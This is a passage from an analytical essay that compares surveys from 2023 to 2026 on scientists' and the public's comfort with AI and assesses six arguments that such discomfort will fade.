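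Wiley's October 2025 results show that researchers adopted AI faster than the public and lowered their expectations of it as they did. According to *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers*, the share using AI for any purpose rose from 57% in 2024 to 84% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of Wiley's listed uses in which respondents thought AI already outperformed people fell from more than half to less than a third.

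AI models improved over that year, so the drop probably means researchers had overestimated the earlier ones. Worry about privacy and security rose from 47% to 58%, and worry about errors rose by a similar amount. Yet 85% said AI had made them more efficient, and almost three-quarters said it had improved both the quality and the quantity of their work. These researchers find AI useful and know its faults. They may be quite comfortable with it, but Wiley's announcement doesn't report how comfortable they are.

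SciPinion has polled its own community of scientists every year since 2023. SciPinion's *Scientists' Evolving Views on AI* compares the first two polls.

| View of AI's potential in one's own field | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Very optimistic | 26.9% | 22.2% |
| Somewhat optimistic | 41.4% | 47.6% |
| Strongly concerned | 5.4% | 8.7% |

Strong concern became more common, while the most optimistic group shrank and the mildly optimistic one grew. Total optimism barely moved, from 68.3% to 69.8%. SciPinion sees a possible sign of growing polarisation in these results, but the optimists became more moderate.

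In 2025 SciPinion asked scientists whether their optimism or pessimism about AI had changed, and received 210 answers. Of the 43 who explained their answers, 21 had become more optimistic or less pessimistic, 14 had moved the other way and seven had not changed. Those who warmed to AI often said they had seen it work. One said that using it to analyse genetic material and model proteins had removed their initial scepticism. Most of those who became gloomier wrote about AI's effects on other people, mentioning students who had stopped reading, workers who had lost their jobs and companies that turned out to be fake. Only a few complained about the tools' mistakes.

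These comments are the closest thing to evidence about individual scientists changing their minds, but people don't always remember or label their past opinions accurately. One respondent ticked "optimism increased" but described going from unquestioning optimism to caution.

SciPinion's *AI in Scientific Practice* (2026) added a question about whether scientists' views came mainly from using AI or from elsewhere, which only 62 people answered. Of the ten whose explanations SciPinion published, seven credited a mixture of personal experience and outside influences, three mainly outside influences, and none mainly their own use. This sample is far too small to generalise from, but if it is typical, scientists could grow comfortable using chatbots themselves and still become more worried about AI because of what they read and what happens to their students.

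### Polls that look comparable but aren't

Nature polled its readers about AI in 2023 and again in 2026, when 48% felt negative about it. Nature called the two sets of results similar, but different kinds of people answered. Of the more than 1,600 researchers polled in 2023, 48% developed or studied AI, 30% used it in their research and 22% did neither, according to DailyAI's *Science journal Nature surveys 1,600 researchers about AI* (2023). In 2026, 34% of respondents said they never used AI in their research. AI use grew fastest in the years between the polls, so the larger share of non-users in 2026 is unlikely to mean that scientists were abandoning AI.

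The questions differed too. Library Learning Space's *A Nature survey finds that scientists are concerned, as well as excited* (2023) reports that more than half of the respondents in 2023 expected AI tools to become "very important" or "essential" to their field within a decade. People can expect AI to matter without welcoming it, so this figure can't be a baseline for the 48% who felt negative three years later.

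Comparing Nature's 2026 poll with a 2024 survey by the publisher Elsevier would be even more misleading. Times Higher Education's *One in three researchers now using ChatGPT at work* (2024) reports that, of more than 2,200 researchers Elsevier surveyed, 1% felt negative about AI, 41% felt positive, 48% had mixed feelings and 10% were unsure. Much of the apparent rise in hostility, from 1% in the Elsevier survey to 48% in Nature's poll two years later, must come from differences in who answered and what choices they had. Someone who dislikes AI but finds it useful could easily choose "mixed feelings".

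Answers to one repeated survey question did become more positive. IOP Publishing (2025), a physics journal publisher, asked physical scientists what effect they expected generative AI to have on peer review. The share who expected a positive effect rose from 29% in 2024 to 41% in 2025, and junior researchers were more positive than senior ones. IOP cautions that the second sample was much smaller and came from a different population. IOP also found that 32% had used generative AI when reviewing, and 57% would be unhappy if a reviewer used it to write a report on their own paper.

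The researchers who told Wiley in 2024 that AI would be mainstream within two years were right that its use would spread. There is much less evidence of acceptance, given the views of IOP's reviewers and of respondents to the 2026 Nature poll.

### Does using AI make people comfortable with it?

Frequent users are usually more comfortable with AI than other people, as the PhD students' answers showed, although students early in their PhDs were no more comfortable than later ones. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried* (2025) also found that heavier users among computing students at several institutions were more optimistic and excited about generative AI, and less sceptical and worried. But college and university students reported more critical shifts in their views than high-school students did.

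As with the PhD students, a survey taken at one time can't show whether using AI makes people more comfortable with it or whether people who are already comfortable are more likely to use it. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own analysis of Pew's data.

Suppose that in 2028 a survey finds that 55% of scientists who use AI are comfortable with it, compared with 40% of those who don't. The table shows two ways this could have happened, assuming that none of the scientists used AI in 2026.

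| | Later users, 2026 | Later users, 2028 | Non-users, 2026 | Non-users, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI changes minds | 40% | 55% | 40% | 40% |
| Comfortable people choose to use AI | 55% | 55% | 40% | 40% |

The 2028 columns are identical, so surveyors could tell the two histories apart only if they had also questioned the same people in 2026. Even then, a rise in comfort among new users might have a cause other than using AI. A laboratory that introduces AI may also train its staff and write clear rules, and the rules may have put people at ease.

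An experiment would deal with that problem. The *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) asked some participants to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, while others used AI as usual. Both groups reported weekly how attached they felt to AI. A university could test scientists' comfort with AI by giving an AI subscription to a random half of those who wanted one, then surveying both halves a year later.

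Researchers have tracked the attitudes of the same people over time, but those people were not scientists. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed 114 people three times over more than a year. Participants reported becoming more dependent on AI, while their average scores fell for both positive attitudes (from 3.84 to 3.65) and negative attitudes (from 3.45 to 3.17). The negative score rose slightly before it fell, so a study that stopped at the second round would have found negative attitudes increasing.

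The participants' positive and negative feelings about AI both weakened. Pew asks which feeling is stronger, so its question could miss a change like this. Someone whose concern and excitement both fade by half may still be more concerned than excited. Some of the stable 52% may therefore be less troubled than they were in 2023, though the study is too small to show that this happened across the country.

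Any change of mind may also come early. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a small field study, software developers used AI at work and then said whether this had affected their view of it. Those who said yes had used AI less beforehand and were less skilled with it. Regular users said they already knew its benefits and shortcomings. If scientists are similar, familiarity has already changed the views of most weekly users as much as it will, and many of them are still uneasy.

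A good long-term survey would ask about use, specific objections and overall attitude separately. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) did this with Chinese painters, surveying and interviewing them every year. It asked separately how often they used AI in their work, whether it made art more uniform, and whether they felt positive about it overall. The same design would work for scientists, who could be using AI more each year without giving up any of their objections.

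Some of the data needed to track individuals' attitudes over time may already exist. The Annenberg Public Policy Center switched to a standing panel in 2023–24 so that it could observe changes in individuals, according to its *Annenberg Survey Finds Public Perceptions of Scientists' Credibility Slips*. Pew could look for panel members who answered in more than one year. At least two of the ten scientists whose comments SciPinion published in 2026 had also commented in 2025, so SciPinion could link some of its respondents' answers too.

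### How the six arguments have fared

None of the six arguments for expecting discomfort to fade has clear support yet. The table marks each as supported, contradicted or untested.

| Argument | Verdict so far | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People get used to AI | Contradicted for the public, untested for scientists | Public concern has not fallen as use has grown, and surveys of scientists don't follow individuals |
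| The tools improve | Contradicted | Researchers' worry about errors rose while AI models got better |
| Younger people replace older ones | Contradicted | Young Americans are now about as worried as those over 65, and newer PhD students are no more at ease than later ones |
| Competition changes opinions | Untested | Nobody has gone back to reluctant users to ask whether they now approve |
| Benefits win people over | Untested | No AI-assisted discovery has yet visibly changed most people's lives |
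| People stop noticing AI | Untested | Nobody has repeated the same labelling experiment over several years |

The conclusion about better tools is the most likely to change. Wiley's latest figures date from August 2025, and AI has become much more capable since. Worry about errors could have fallen after these surveys were done, but that would not confirm that better tools ease discomfort unless discomfort fell too.

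The evidence on age is more mixed among researchers than among the public. IOP found that junior researchers were more positive than senior ones about AI in peer review, perhaps because they had less experience of reviewing. But young Americans' opinions changed so much in two years that a gap between age groups in one survey is a poor guide to attitudes over the next 20 years.

The little evidence on competition leans against the argument that people who feel forced to use AI will come to accept it. SciPinion's respondents were about as optimistic in 2024 as in 2023. But one year is a short time for attitudes to change, and people can be optimistic about AI's potential without approving of how colleagues use it.

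Two of the surveys asked their questions both before and after the Nobel Prizes of October 2024, which gives a partial test of whether AI's success in science wins people over. In Pew's series, 51% were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. In the Annenberg study, the overall rating of AI scientists didn't change significantly between February 2024 and February 2025, though the rating for personal benefit rose more than any other. Neither survey asked whether people had heard about the prizes, and predicting protein structures is a much less visible benefit than a cure.

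People may already be losing track of AI in everyday tools. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 60% of Americans said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and 10% weren't sure whether they ever had. Researchers could test whether AI's involvement in science is starting to matter less to people by repeating Niszczota and Conway's 2023 study, which compared how people rated delegating research to a language model and to a PhD student. If people mind less now, the gap should have shrunk.
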